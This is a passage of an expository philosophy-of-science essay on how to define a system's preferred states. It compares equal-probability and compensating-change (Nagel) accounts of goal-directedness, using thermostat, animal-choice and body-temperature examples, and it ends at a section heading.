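# Preferred States and the Definition of Goal-Directed Systems

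## What it means for a system to prefer a state

A goal-directed system is one whose behaviour tends towards some of its possible states, called its preferred states, rather than others. The usual examples are thermostats, guided missiles and warm-blooded animals. Philosophers also call such systems *teleological*, from the Greek *telos*, meaning "end". They are studied in the philosophy of science and in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and much of the classic work dates from the 1940s to the 1970s. The central difficulty is that "prefer" describes something people, and perhaps animals, do, while many of these systems have no mind.

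It is natural to say that a thermostat set to 20 degrees Celsius prefers 20 degrees to 15. If we said this of a person, we might mean that she feels better at 20, judges it healthier, or will pay for the heating. The thermostat is a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and so opens or closes an electrical contact. Saying that it has a preference can only be a claim about behaviour: how much of the time the room is at 20 degrees, where the temperature goes from 15 or from 25, and what happens after somebody opens a window. One could argue that the preference really belongs to whoever chose the setting, but the room would behave in exactly the same way if the dial had slipped to 20 by accident, and the definitions try to capture this behaviour.

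### One room and two variables

A system, here, is a set of variables that an investigator picks out because they interact. Andrew (1961), in *Criteria for Systems Models and Their Application to a Sociological Theory*, a doctoral thesis on the study of organisations, treats this choice as partly conventional. The investigator uses common sense to propose the variables, but only a test can show whether they interact and whether they are the ones that matter. The room can be treated as a system with two state variables, the air temperature in whole degrees and whether the heater is on or off. Whatever else acts on them, such as the weather, the window, and the people who come in and out, is the environment. Andrew decides against including all outside influences in the system, because it would then grow almost without end.

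A state description gives the value of each state variable at one time, for example (18, on). A law of behaviour tells which description comes next. Suppose that every ten minutes the air warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. At the new temperature the contact then closes if the air is at 19 or below, opens if it is at 21 or above, and stays as it was at 20. From (16, on) this law gives

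(17, on), (18, on), (19, on), (20, on), (21, off), (20, off), (19, on), (20, on)

and so on round the same loop of four for as long as nobody interferes. A sequence of this sort is a trajectory.

The law is deterministic in a sense that Andrew takes from the philosopher Richard Rudner, who held that a deterministic theory, given an initial state description and a lapse of time, yields "one and only one terminal state description". Andrew adds that "deterministic" describes the theory, and only with regard to the variables it mentions. For example, an observer who records only the room's temperature will see 20 followed sometimes by 21 and sometimes by 19, so the changes seem unpredictable. They become predictable when the description includes the heater.

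Strictly, this room keeps to a set of four descriptions, and "20 degrees" is shorthand for that set. Its temperature never settles at 20. The description (20, on) holds for one step in four, as does (21, off). The temperature is 20 for two steps in four, because (20, on) and (20, off) share that property. The temperature stays within the range from 19 to 21 for all four steps, but that range also includes (19, off), which is not in the set. Somebody could bring about (19, off) by flicking the switch, and the room would then cool to 18 before it recovered. A better regulator, with a valve that let in just as much heat as the walls lost, could come to rest at a single description. A preferred state may therefore be one state, a range of values, or a property that many otherwise different states share, and a claim about preference is incomplete unless it specifies which.

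A claim that a system prefers a state also has to name the variables it covers. Andrew notes that a system can be teleological with regard to some of its variables and not others. The room prefers a temperature but no particular heater setting, since the heater goes on and off to maintain that temperature.

In the example, both (18, on) and (20, off) lead to (19, on), so two trajectories merge. Physicists represent a system's possible states as points in a space and its possible histories as lines through it. *Probability in Deterministic Physics* (2009) states that in a closed system under a deterministic theory, at most one trajectory runs through each point. Two different starts in such a system therefore never arrive at the same complete state. The rule does not apply to the room because the room is open (heat comes in from the heater and leaks out through the walls) and because the two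 variables leave out nearly everything about the air. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, as Andrew reports, thought that only open systems could reach the same final state from different starts. The rule supports a weaker conclusion. Where trajectories never meet, a preferred state that the system reaches from many starts cannot be a single complete description, but at most a property that many descriptions share.

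### Why philosophers wanted a definition without minds

"The heater came on in order to bring the room to 20 degrees" seems to explain an event by something that happens later. This is odd, because the room's later temperature cannot switch the heater on. For human action, the usual solution is to cite an intention, which Andrew illustrates with the thesis she was writing. Someone who gives up all social life to finish a thesis is moved by her present intention to finish it, which is an ordinary earlier cause, rather than by the finished thesis.

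Appealing to intention makes the rest of the problem worse. If goals depend on intentions, then systems without intentions have no goals, and talk of purpose in a kidney or a thermostat is at best a figure of speech. Vitalists held that a vital force outside the material realm animates living things, but this doesn't explain purpose in a thermostat, which isn't alive.

A second repair is to translate statements about function into plainer ones. Andrew takes the statement that anxiety has the function of keeping disturbing memories out of a person's mind and translates it as saying that unless the person is anxious, certain disturbing memories come back. The two sentences differ in emphasis but have the same factual content. Translation may be enough for many statements about the function of a part, but it leaves unexplained why systems that regulate and adapt keep reaching the same state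 as their circumstances change. Andrew's first formula, that a teleological system has a propensity to select certain of its possible end states, does not help much here because "select" needs explaining as much as "prefer" did.

Many mid-twentieth-century accounts tried to explain goal-directedness in terms a physicist could accept, using only present states and laws. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tied purpose to feedback in 1943. T. W. Simon's *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) reports that most later philosophers who addressed the question tried to show that teleological terms were unnecessary. Simon lists Richard Braithwaite, Ernest Nagel and Gerd Sommerhoff as having tried this for goal-direction and purpose, and names Charles Taylor and Larry Wright as notable exceptions. Taylor contrasted teleological laws with the law of inertia, which favours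 no direction over another. A teleological law singles out one result as the one that will come about unless something interferes, and Taylor did not think this asymmetry was a defect to be removed.

The question also matters outside biology. If explanation by goals were a distinct kind of explanation, the sciences that depend on it would need their own method, and the social sciences depend on it heavily. Rudner, who edited the journal *Philosophy of Science* from 1959 to 1975, was among those who resisted this conclusion. *Neo-positivist philosophy of social science* (2009) describes him as an important figure in applying the logical empiricists' picture of science to the study of society. The last chapter of Rudner's *Philosophy of social science* (1966) is titled "Functionalism and other problems of teleological inquiry".

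The programme also faces a sceptical objection from the other side. Every equilibrium depends on conditions, as every other effect does, so people may call this one an "end" only because they like to be warm. The word would then describe their interest in the room, not the room itself. Answering this objection requires a difference in behaviour that would exist even if nobody cared about the temperature. Both of the accounts that follow are attempts to find one.

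### Unequal probability and compensating changes

On the equiprobability account, a system prefers a state if it is in that state, or chooses it, more often than it would if all states were equally probable. On the compensatory-law account, a system prefers a state if its behaviour follows a law under which other changes offset those that would move it out of that state.

Both ideas are already present, a few paragraphs apart, in Andrew's thesis, which develops a paper that Rudner gave in 1959 at a research conference of the Michigan Department of Mental Health. The first idea defines preference by counting the initial state descriptions from which the laws lead to each end state. Andrew calls this count the end state's s-number. The system prefers E1 to E2 if E1 has the larger s-number, and the goal state is the end state with the largest s-number. Rudner's illustration had three elements,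 each of which could lie in any of three ranges, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible starting combinations. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 15 of these lead to E1, 9 to E2 and 3 to E3. If the system had no preference, 9 would lead to each end state. Since 15 lead to E1, the system prefers E1.

Rudner saw that this count works only if every initial state description is equally probable. The system then ends in E1 with probability 15/27, or about 56 per cent, compared with the one-third that an even division would give. But if the three initial states that lead to E3 make up nine-tenths of those that actually occur, the system ends in E3 nine times out of ten, though we would still identify E1 as the goal by counting. Andrew calls the condition "the equiprobability criterion" and doubts that many teleological systems meet it.

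The first label seems to come from here, although its meaning has shifted a little. In Andrew, the equal probabilities belong to the starting states, whereas in the account above they belong to the end states or choices and serve as the baseline that would hold if the system had no preference. The two uses are connected because we can infer that an end is highly probable from the large number of starting states that lead to it only if those states are equally likely. This condition matters for systems whose starting states lead to different ends. In the thermostat room, every starting state leads to the same loop of four descriptions, so it makes no difference which ones are common.

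Because so few systems meet it, Andrew turns to a different definition. Suppose one variable changes between time t and a later time t1. The system shows a preference for its state to the degree that the other variables are likely to change so that the sum of all the variables at t1 equals the sum at t. She calls this probability, p, the degree of goal directedness. If the system is not yet in its goal state, p is the probability that, given the value of one variable, the others take values that bring the total to the goal. These two cases match Andrew's distinction, which she stresses, between persistence *in* a goal state and persistence *towards* one. The room persists in its goal state when somebody opens a window while it is at 20 degrees and the heater runs for longer, and it persists towards that state when it warms up from 16.

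"The same sum" is better read as "the same goal property", whatever values the separate variables have. A literal sum is impossible because nobody can add a temperature to the position of a switch, and Andrew herself allows variables without numbers, such as sacred and profane. On this reading, her definition comes close to Nagel's analysis, in which a change in one part of a system may be "compensated by altered states" in the others. "Compensatory law" is then best read as a law that the changes compensate for one another. *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 2001) still uses this idea, defining control as "maintenance of a goal by active compensation of perturbations".

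Andrew's second definition also contains a probability, but the two accounts use probabilities of different things. The first uses the probability that the system is found in a state or ends there. The second uses the probability that an offsetting change follows a disturbance. A system can have a high probability of one kind and a low probability of the other. A loaded die that shows six in half its throws does so three times as often as a fair die, but if someone turns it by hand to show a three, it stays on three. In a house whose front door is open most of the day, a room with a small heater is seldom at 20 degrees, but the heater comes on whenever the temperature falls, and the room returns to 20 degrees when somebody shuts the door. Someone who would call the heater goal-directed but not the die already leans towards the second account.

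Whichever account is right, we can still ask whether a teleological system must prefer some ways of acting as well as some end states. The room prefers a temperature but has one fixed way of reaching it, whereas an animal that finds its usual path blocked tries another. Andrew thinks a system can be teleological without preferring some ways of acting to others. In her summary, teleological systems reach their goals from different starting states, by various means and under various conditions, and she regards the means as the least important of these. Systems often find their means by trial and error, and a means that worked once may never work again.

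## An animal choosing between two dishes and the equal-probability account

An animal enters a pen with one dish of food on its left and another on its right. Over 100 visits, it goes to the left dish 80 times. Most people watching would say it prefers the left dish. On the equal-probability account, it does, because it chooses that dish more often than it would if both choices were equally probable.

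The account does not rely on the animal having a mind, though it may well have one. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) distinguishes between having preferences, which means producing internal states that represent the expected values of outcomes or actions, and exhibiting them, which means behaving in a way that more or less consistently maximises something. The economist Paul Samuelson used the behavioural notion in 1938, when he tried to remove any reference to utility from the theory of consumer choice. The equal-probability account also concerns behaviour, but it demands even less, since it requires only that some frequencies be unequal.

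### From 80 visits to a preference

Written out in full, the inference has seven steps.

1. On each visit the animal goes to exactly one of the two dishes.
2. If it preferred neither dish, it would go to each with probability 1/2.
3. Its choice on one visit does not affect its choice on any other.
4. Without a preference, it would therefore go left 100 × 1/2 = 50 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 5.
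5. It went left 80 times, which is six standard deviations above 50.
6. Chance alone would produce 80 or more left visits about once in 1.8 billion such series.
7. So the animal prefers the left dish.

The standard deviation measures how far results typically stray from the average. Here about 96 series in 100 would give between 40 and 60 left visits. An experimenter can make the first step true by keeping the animal in the pen until it has visited one dish. The third step is harder to guarantee. Suppose the animal picks a dish at random each morning and keeps to it for all 20 visits that day. The 100 visits then amount to only five choices. The animal will make at least 80 left visits if it picks the left dish on at least four of the five mornings, which has a probability of 6 in 32, or 19 per cent, rather than about one in a billion.

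The calculation also does not measure how strong a preference is. An animal that went left 5,150 times in 10,000 would be three standard deviations above the average. That is good evidence that its odds are not exactly even, but they are very nearly even.

If the visits are independent, the arithmetic rules out a probability of 1/2 for each dish. But this doesn't establish that the animal prefers the food in the left dish, because an animal that likes both foods equally may have other reasons for going left.

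### A nearer dish, a habit and a lid

The left dish might be one metre from the door and the right dish four. Spurrett lists the disadvantages an action can have for an animal: it can use up energy, water and salt, take time, expose the animal to predators, and keep it from doing something else. Most of these are greater on a longer walk. An animal that likes the two foods equally will therefore go mostly to the left, and it may do so even if it likes the food on the right a little better.

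The animal might instead tend to turn left wherever it is. It would then go left about 80 times in 100 even if both dishes held the same food. *Response Strengths and Choice Probability* (Bower, 1960) describes simple choice experiments as putting two or more "instrumental responses", actions that an animal performs for their results, into competition. On this view, the 80 to 20 ratio compares turning left with turning right, and the food is only one of the things that could have strengthened the left turn.

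The dishes might also have lids, with the left one easy to open and the right one likely to jam. The animal may have learned to go to the left dish because it usually gets a meal there.

If the animal chooses one dish more often, this shows at most that it favours one combination of food, place, walk and lid over another. An experimenter has to vary these separately to find out which of them matters. A defender of the account could fairly reply that the animal prefers something in every case, whether a short walk, a left turn or an easy lid, but they would then have to give up the original conclusion.

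For example, the experimenter can put food X on the left and food Y on the right for 50 visits, then swap them for another 50. The table gives three invented results.

| What decides the choice | Visits to X when X is on the left | Visits to X when X is on the right | All visits to X | All visits to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80 | 50 |
| The side | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 | 80 |
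| Both | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 80 | 60 |

If the foods are swapped for half of the visits, an animal that chooses by side still goes left 80 times in 100 but shows no preference between the foods. Swapping also controls for one dish being nearer, since each food is near for half of the visits. It does not control for differences between the lids if each food keeps its own lid.

### Ackoff and Emery's measure

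Because of the lid, we need to distinguish how much the animal wants a food from how reliably a visit to the dish gets it. Churchman and Ackoff (1954) drew this distinction for decision-makers generally in *An Approximate Measure of Value*. They separated a course of action's efficiency in producing an outcome from the outcome's importance, and estimated importance from the choices people make or say they would make.

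Ackoff (1962), in *A definitial note on cooperation, conflict, and competition*, assigns a symbol to each part of the decision:

- Pᵢ is the probability that an individual chooses action Cᵢ in its environment.
- Eᵢⱼ is the probability that outcome Oⱼ occurs if the individual chooses Cᵢ. This is the efficiency of the action for that outcome.
- Vⱼ is the relative value of outcome Oⱼ to the individual. These values usually add up to 1.

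C₁ is going to the left dish and C₂ is going to the right dish. The outcomes are eating X from the left dish (O₁), eating Y from the right dish (O₂) and eating nothing (O₃). If the left lid opens eight times in ten and the right lid four times in ten, then E₁₁ = 0.8 and E₂₂ = 0.4. The experimenter can measure both probabilities without assuming anything about preference, by offering one dish at a time and counting how often this animal gets it open.

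It's tempting to correct the 80 visits for the lids by arithmetic, but the correction depends on how the animal turns values and efficiencies into choices. Suppose that it divides its visits in proportion to value multiplied by efficiency. Then

P₁/P₂ = (V₁ × E₁₁)/(V₂ × E₂₂)

so 4 = 2 × V₁/V₂, and the animal values X twice as much as Y. But suppose instead that it aims for whichever dish has the larger product and goes to the other dish only by mistake. The 80 visits then show only that V₁ × 0.8 is greater than V₂ × 0.4, or that V₁ is more than half of V₂. The animal might even value Y more than X. The same counts support different conclusions under the two rules, and nothing in the counts tells us which rule the animal follows.

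In *On Purposeful Systems*, Ackoff and the psychologist Fred Emery avoid this problem by measuring preference where the available actions are equally efficient. The book moves from mechanism through function and choice to goal-seeking systems and then purposeful ones, which it treats as different kinds. In the pen, equal efficiency means fitting lids that always open. Then E₁₁ = E₂₂ = 1, the probability of going left is also the probability of eating X, and V₁ can be set equal to P₁. If the animal still goes left 80 times in 100, the relative value for it of X is about 0.8 and of Y about 0.2, where 0.5 each would mean indifference.

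"Equally efficient" must mean here that going left is as good a way of getting X as going right is of getting Y. If both dishes held X, the two actions would be equally efficient for the same outcome, and an animal that still went left 80 times in 100 would have a preference between the actions, not between foods.

This test does not quite fit Ackoff's definition of a purposeful state. Ackoff requires that an individual have at least two available actions, that it value some outcome, and that both actions have some efficiency for that outcome, but not the same efficiency. With perfect lids, going left has efficiency 1 for X and going right has efficiency 0, so the third condition fails for both foods. Taken literally, the definition means the animal is not in a purposeful state, even though this is the cleanest test of preference. The experimenter could satisfy the condition by putting the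 foods in the wrong dishes one time in ten. The efficiencies would then be 0.9 and 0.1 for X, and the reverse for Y, and the test would still be fair.

The more serious limitation is that equal efficiency, in Ackoff's sense, deals only with the lids. A dish four metres away may yield its food as reliably as a dish one metre away, so the two visits are equally efficient even though one takes more effort. Spurrett instead calls actions efficient when they achieve more of an organism's goals with less effort, which makes visiting the distant dish less efficient. To deal with distance, the experimenter must either equalise the effort too or count "X after a short walk" and "X after a long walk" as different outcomes. Neither step rules out a habit of turning left, which doesn't depend on any difference between the dishes. The experimenter can detect that habit only by swapping the foods.

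An animal that has never looked into the right dish may go left every time, however much it would like what is in that dish. *Towards a Behavioral Theory of Communication* (Ackoff, 1958) defines the amount of information in a purposeful state through the probabilities of choice. If that is right, those probabilities depend on what the chooser knows as well as on what it values, so the measure of preference makes sense only once the animal knows what is in both dishes.

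### From choices to time spent in a state

Many goal-directed systems pass from one state to another without doing anything like visiting a dish. The account extends to these systems by replacing the share of choices with the share of time spent in each state, which an observer can record.

The extension requires a choice between counting the time a system spends in a state and counting how often it enters that state. Imagine a system that enters six states, A to F, equally often. It stays in A for ten minutes each time and in each of the others for three. Visiting all six once takes 25 minutes, so the system spends 40 per cent of its time in A and 12 per cent in each of the others. It seems to prefer A if we count minutes, but has no preference if we count entries. Counting minutes is not obviously better, since drivers on a motorway spend a disproportionate part of their journey in traffic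 jams without trying to reach them.

Checking the system every second for a day gives 86,400 readings, but nearly all of them repeat the previous one. The formula that gave a standard deviation of 5 for the animal would therefore greatly overstate the evidence, for the same reason as when the animal chose a dish only once a day.

### Six states, two states or nine

If we set these problems aside and accept the figures, the system spends 40 per cent of its time in A and 12 per cent in each other state. If the six states were equally probable, it would spend one-sixth of its time, or 16.7 per cent, in each. A's share is well above this, so the system prefers A.

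If the same system is described as having two states, A and not-A, each would be expected to take up half of the time. A takes up only 40 per cent, so the system now prefers not-A. If A is instead divided into four equally common varieties, the system has nine states. Each variety takes up 10 per cent of the time, which is less than one-ninth, so the system prefers none of them.

| Description | Equal share | Above the equal share | Below the equal share |
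|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F | 16.7% | A (40%) | B to F (12% each) |
| A, not-A | 50% | not-A (60%) | A (40%) |
| Four varieties of A, then B to F | 11.1% | B to F (12% each) | each variety of A (10%) |

The system behaves identically in all three rows. A state that takes up a fraction q of the time exceeds its equal share whenever the description contains more than 1/q states, which for A means three or more. An investigator can therefore make any state, however rare, count as preferred by dividing the other states finely enough, and can make the preference for A disappear by lumping the other states together.

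The animal example has the same weakness, because its baseline depends on how the options are counted. If an empty corner of the pen counted as a third option, the baseline would fall from one-half to one-third. Rudner's count of starting combinations has this weakness too, since dividing one of the ranges in two would change the totals.

Making all the states the same size does not help, because size depends on the scale. Suppose the animal takes between one and two seconds to cross the last metre to a dish, so its speed is between 0.5 and 1 metres per second. A crossing counts as fast if it takes less than 1.5 seconds, which means a speed of more than two-thirds of a metre per second. Half of all crossings should be fast if equal intervals of time are equally probable, but two-thirds should be fast if equal intervals of speed are equally probable. An animal that makes 60 per cent of its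 crossings fast would therefore prefer speed on the first baseline and slowness on the second.

### What could fix the description and the baseline

If we let the investigator's interests decide how many states to count, we concede the sceptic's point that a preferred state is just a state that somebody happens to find interesting. The count would be two for somebody who cares only whether the system is in A, and six for somebody who cares about all six states.

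A more promising idea is to distinguish states according to the system's own laws. If B, C, D, E and F all have the same effects on what the system does next, there is a case for treating them as one state. This grouping would not be arbitrary, but it would not provide a baseline, because states with different effects need not be equally probable when no preference is at work. For example, winning and losing a lottery have very different effects on a ticket's owner, but losing is much more probable.

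The baseline also cannot be based on ignorance, though people often treat possibilities as equally probable because they know no reason to favour one over another. Andrew, drawing on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, distinguishes the degree to which evidence confirms a claim from an event's long-run relative frequency, and defines goal-directedness using the second kind of probability. The baseline for a system's behaviour has to be a frequency too, because comparing how often a system is in A with how little somebody knows about it would teach us nothing about the system.

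The best way to defend the account is to take the baseline from physics. Suppose a speck of dust drifts in a sealed box with six connected compartments and spends 40 per cent of its time in compartment A. If nothing draws it to one place, it should spend time in each compartment in proportion to the compartment's volume. If A fills 40 per cent of the box and each of the others fills 12 per cent, we should expect the speck's time in A to be 40 per cent without any preference. If A fills only one-sixth of the box, 40 per cent is more than we should expect, and the excess needs explaining.

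This also solves the grouping problem, because volumes add up. When A fills one-sixth of the box, the baseline for not-A is 83.3 per cent, and the speck spends only 60 per cent of its time there, so the two-state description now agrees with the six-state one. If we divide A into four equal parts, each has a baseline of about 4.2 per cent, and the speck spends 10 per cent of its time in each, which is still above the baseline. The problem in the table came from reassigning equal shares whenever the description changed. Once we fix the baseline probabilities at the finest level, the baseline for any larger state is the sum of those for its parts. The account no longer needs equal probability, only a reason for the baseline that doesn't depend on how we describe the states.

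Physics sometimes supplies such a reason. For an isolated gas, physicists assign equal probability to equal volumes in the space of all the positions and momenta that its particles could have, partly because the laws of motion preserve those volumes over time. But thermostats and animals exchange heat and matter with their surroundings, and no similarly general rule covers them. A deeper problem is that if we apply physics to the complete system, including whatever keeps it in A, we will predict that it spends 40 per cent of its time in A, as it actually does. The baseline has to leave something out, because otherwise no system would ever count as preferring anything.

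We would naturally leave out the mechanism that we suspect produces the preference. To find out whether 20 degrees is a preferred state of the room with the thermostat, we can disconnect the thermostat and measure how much of the time the room is at 20 anyway. The psychologist William Powers made a related comparison between the variation we should expect if nothing were in control and the variation we observe. Ackoff measures cooperation similarly, as the expected value of one party's situation with the other party present minus its expected value with the other party absent.

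The comparison works well for the animal. Suppose it can tell the two foods apart only by smell and hasn't had a chance to learn which food is where, and the experimenter then blocks its nose for another 100 visits. If it still goes left 80 times, the baseline is 80, whether the cause is the short walk, the habit or the lid, and the original result is no evidence that it prefers X. If it now goes left 50 times, smell accounts for the other 30 visits. The experimenter doesn't have to think of every possible bias in advance, as long as blocking the nose doesn't change any of them.

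That proviso matters, and so does how someone disables the mechanism. A disconnected thermostat might leave the heater off, so that a winter room sinks to 8 degrees, or leave it on, so that the room climbs past 30. The room is at 20 degrees less often than before in both cases, so the conclusion is secure. On a mild day, however, the room might stay at 20 with the heater off, and the comparison would then show no preference. The investigator therefore has to compare the two systems over a range of conditions. Andrew's method for analysing teleological systems includes a similar step, in which she specifies the ranges over which their variables can vary or are likely to vary.

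Calling a part "the mechanism" before we know that there is a preference risks some circularity. An investigator can reduce this risk by disabling the parts one at a time and seeing which of them makes a difference. But a part can make a difference without directing the system towards anything. By this test, the loaded die counts as preferring six, because it shows six less often once somebody takes out the lead weight. The test can also miss a working regulator. If the front door of the house with the small heater stays open all winter, the room may never reach 20 degrees, with or without the thermostat, so the two records of time at 20 degrees will be identical.

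## Body temperature and the account by compensating changes

A healthy person's internal temperature stays between about 97 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, or roughly 36 to 37 degrees Celsius. So does the temperature of a jar of water in an incubator set to 98 degrees Fahrenheit. Over a day, both spend the same share of the time in that range. But if the person and the jar are moved to a room at 50 degrees, the water cools to 50, while the blood vessels near the person's skin narrow, her muscles start to shiver, and her temperature stays about the same.

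On the compensatory-law account, that range is the body's preferred state because changes in some of its parts offset changes elsewhere that would take it out of the range. Nothing in the jar offsets changes in this way. Ernest Nagel gave the account its best-known form in a 1953 article and again in *The Structure of Science* (1961), using body temperature as his example.

### Nagel's definition

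Nagel starts with a system S and a property G that S has or could have. Here S is the body, and G is having an internal temperature between 97 and 99 degrees. He assumes for the moment that the surroundings stay constant and that only three parts of S affect whether it has G. A, B and C stand for the states of these parts, and a subscript marks a particular value, so (A₀, B₀, C₀) describes everything about S at one time that matters for G. Nagel's A is the width of the blood vessels near the skin, and his B is the state of the thyroid gland. We can let C be how hard the muscles are shivering.

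Each variable can take only certain values. Nagel points out, for example, that a blood vessel cannot be five feet wide. Within these limits, any value of one variable must be able to occur with any values of the others. Bedau reports in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that Nagel later used this independence requirement to exclude systems that merely come to rest.

A G-state is a state in which S has G, or from which S will go on to acquire G. Suppose a swimmer climbs out of a cold lake with a body temperature of 96 degrees, and shivering will bring it back to 98 within the hour. She is in a G-state, although she does not yet have G.

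Not every state is a G-state. If the thyroid becomes acutely overactive, there may be no width of the blood vessels that would bring the temperature into the range. Some properties have no G-states. For example, no state of a human body leads to an internal temperature between 150 and 160 degrees. Where several G-states are possible, Nagel assumes that the system's earlier state determines which one occurs.

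Now suppose a drug widens the vessels near the skin, so that the body loses heat faster. If nothing else changed, its temperature would fall below 97. But the muscles shiver, the body produces more heat, and it stays in the range. Nagel generalises this into four conditions, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. S has several parts whose states affect whether it has G, and these states can vary independently of each other.
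2. S is in a G-state at some time during a period T, and A then changes in a way that would, by itself, take S out of its G-states. This is a *primary variation*. The values that A can take as a result form a class, K′(A), with more than one member.
3. B and C then change as well, in a way that would also take S out of its G-states if A had not changed. These are *adaptive variations*, and the pairs of values they lead to form a class K′(BC).
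4. Each value in K′(A) corresponds to exactly one pair in K′(BC), and the reverse. When A has one of these values and B and C have the corresponding pair, S is in a G-state.

If all four hold, the parts of S are *directively organised* with respect to G during T. The third condition excludes changes that merely happen at the same time as the primary variation. A body that shivered just as hard with its vessels at their old width would get too hot, so the shivering affects the temperature. The compensation need not involve every part. In Nagel's own illustration, one value of A requires changes in both B and C, but another requires a change only in B.

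None of this mentions purposes or requires a later state to cause an earlier one.

Most changes that threaten a person's temperature come from outside, so Nagel then drops the assumption that the surroundings are constant. He adds a variable F for some relevant feature of the environment, such as the air temperature, and treats it like A. This makes the description longer but requires no new idea. He notes, though, that the body makes up for changes in the weather, within limits, while the weather does not make up for changes in the body. This is why we say that a body adapts to the weather and not the reverse.

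### A model with three numbers

Andrew's formula, in which the sum of a system's variables stays the same, makes literal sense if they are all numbers. Suppose A, B and C are whole numbers from 1 to 9, and the system has G when they add up to 10. Of the 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible combinations, 36 have G. The system starts at (3, 3, 4).

Somebody now raises A to 5. The sum becomes 12, so the system loses G. To restore G while A stays at 5, B and C must move to one of the four pairs that add up to 5: (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) or (4, 1). A deterministic law must pick one. Suppose that A stays wherever somebody puts it, and that B and C share the rest of the 10 as evenly as possible, with C taking any extra unit. B and C can each move by only one unit per step. With A at 5, they have 5 to share, so they move to 2 and 3 in a single step, and the sum is 10 again. If B and C had moved to 2 and 3 while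 A stayed at 3, the sum would have been 8, so Nagel's third condition holds too.

The table gives the result for every change in A.

| A moves from 3 to | Sum before B and C respond | B and C settle at | Steps until the sum is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4, 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 4, 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 3, 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 2, 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 13 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 14 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 15 | 1, 1 | 3 |
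| 9 | 16 | 1, 1 | never (it stays at 11) |

The first seven values make up K′(A), and the corresponding pairs make up K′(BC).

If B sticks at 9, the sum cannot be less than 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, so no G-state is possible. This case corresponds to the acutely overactive thyroid. But if B can move, it falls by one unit per step, and the system gets from (3, 9, 4) to (3, 3, 4) in six steps, so (3, 9, 4) is a G-state even though its sum is 16. When all the variables are free to follow the law, every combination in which A is 8 or less leads to a sum of 10. There are therefore 8 × 9 × 9 = 648 G-states, of which only 36 have G.

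This causes a problem for the second condition, which requires that the change in A would by itself take the system out of its G-states. When A rises to 5, the system passes through (5, 3, 4), which is itself a G-state because it leads to (5, 2, 3). The change in A therefore never takes the system out of its G-states. The same is true of any regulator that responds after a disturbance. The condition has to mean that the change would take the system out of its G-states if B and C were prevented from responding. If we hold them at 3 and 4, the sum stays at 12. A physiologist could do something similar by giving a person a drug that prevents sweating and then warming the room. The compensatory-law account, like the best version of the equiprobability account, therefore involves a comparison with a disabled mechanism.

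The one-to-one correspondence is also too strict for Nagel's own example. He says that if B and C have a pair of values from K′(BC), and A does not have the corresponding value, then S is not in a G-state. This is true if G is a sum of exactly 10, but not if G is any sum from 9 to 11. With A at 5, the pair (2, 2) gives a sum of 9, which is within the range, although the law pairs (2, 2) with an A of 6. A temperature between 97 and 99 degrees is also a range, and slightly more or less shivering would usually keep a person within it. It seems better to require only that, for each primary variation, the law produces some adjustment that keeps the system in a G-state.

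### Changes that never occur

Suppose that nobody ever moves A. The system then stays at (3, 3, 4) for as long as it exists, and so does a second system whose three variables are stuck at those values. Both have G all of the time, compared with about 5 per cent of the time if all 729 combinations were equally probable, so both seem to prefer G. Taking the baseline from a disabled mechanism doesn't distinguish them either. If we disconnect whatever moves B and C in the first system, it still stays at (3, 3, 4) because nothing has disturbed it, so by that comparison neither system prefers G.

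But the two systems would behave differently if A were 5. The first would move to (5, 2, 3), and the second would stay at (5, 3, 4). Because the compensatory-law account depends on what a system would do, it lets us attribute a preference to a system that nobody has ever disturbed and deny one to a system that has stayed stable only by luck. This is its main advantage. It also gives a sensible answer for the house with the small heater and the open front door, because the heater would offset smaller changes if somebody shut the door.

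To get this advantage, we have to read Nagel's conditions as claims about what *would* happen. In elementary logic, "If A changes, then B and C change to match" is usually read in a way that makes it true of any system in which A never changes, including the rusted one. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, thinks accounts like Nagel's probably have their best chance when they are formulated in terms of "what would happen if". He notes that Nagel himself used such language when he discussed how the body regulates its water, and that Gerd Sommerhoff had built it into his definitions in 1950.

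We can't observe what would have happened, but we can find out in two ordinary ways, which Andrew takes from Braithwaite. We can deduce it from the causal laws that govern the system, as we did for the table, or infer it from the conditions under which this system, or others like it, reached the same state in the past. We can be confident that a particular woman would shiver in a cold room, even if she has never been in one, because of what we know about muscles and about other people.

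A more serious objection relies on a kind of counterexample also raised against attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen in certain circumstances. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power at the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live until then, even though no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Tugby points out that critics of Nagel had already used cases with the same structure. In 1981, for example, Nissen described a person who has the goal of lifting a heavy weight but would not persist, because she would pull a muscle as soon as she tried.

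The objection doesn't seem very damaging in the case of a thermostat. If a fuse blew every time the temperature began to fall, it would be reasonable to say that the thermostat was not keeping the room at 20 degrees, however well the rest of it worked. The weightlifter example is harder to dismiss, but we are sure of her goal mainly because we know her intention, and the account was supposed to apply to systems without intentions.

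Defenders of the account could add that the mechanism must stay intact during the test, as David Lewis proposed for dispositions. This would deal with the fuse, but not with obstacles that leave the mechanism unharmed. They could also require that there be no obstacles, but Tugby argues that they would then have to define an obstacle. A complete list might never end, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the account makes only the trivial claim that the system would reach G unless something stopped it.

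Nagel's classes can avoid this problem. The claim that the model offsets changes in A to any value from 1 to 8 is not trivial, because somebody could move A to 7 and find that the sum stays at 14. The claim is only about the listed changes, so the list does not have to cover every possible obstacle. The drawback is that "this system prefers G" becomes an abbreviation for "this system offsets these changes to G", and the investigator has to say which changes they are. Tugby is more inclined to treat goal-directedness as a real property of the system, perhaps a kind of disposition, which makes such claims true but does not consist in them. Even if he is right, we would still need the claims as evidence that a system has the property.

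### How many changes a system must offset

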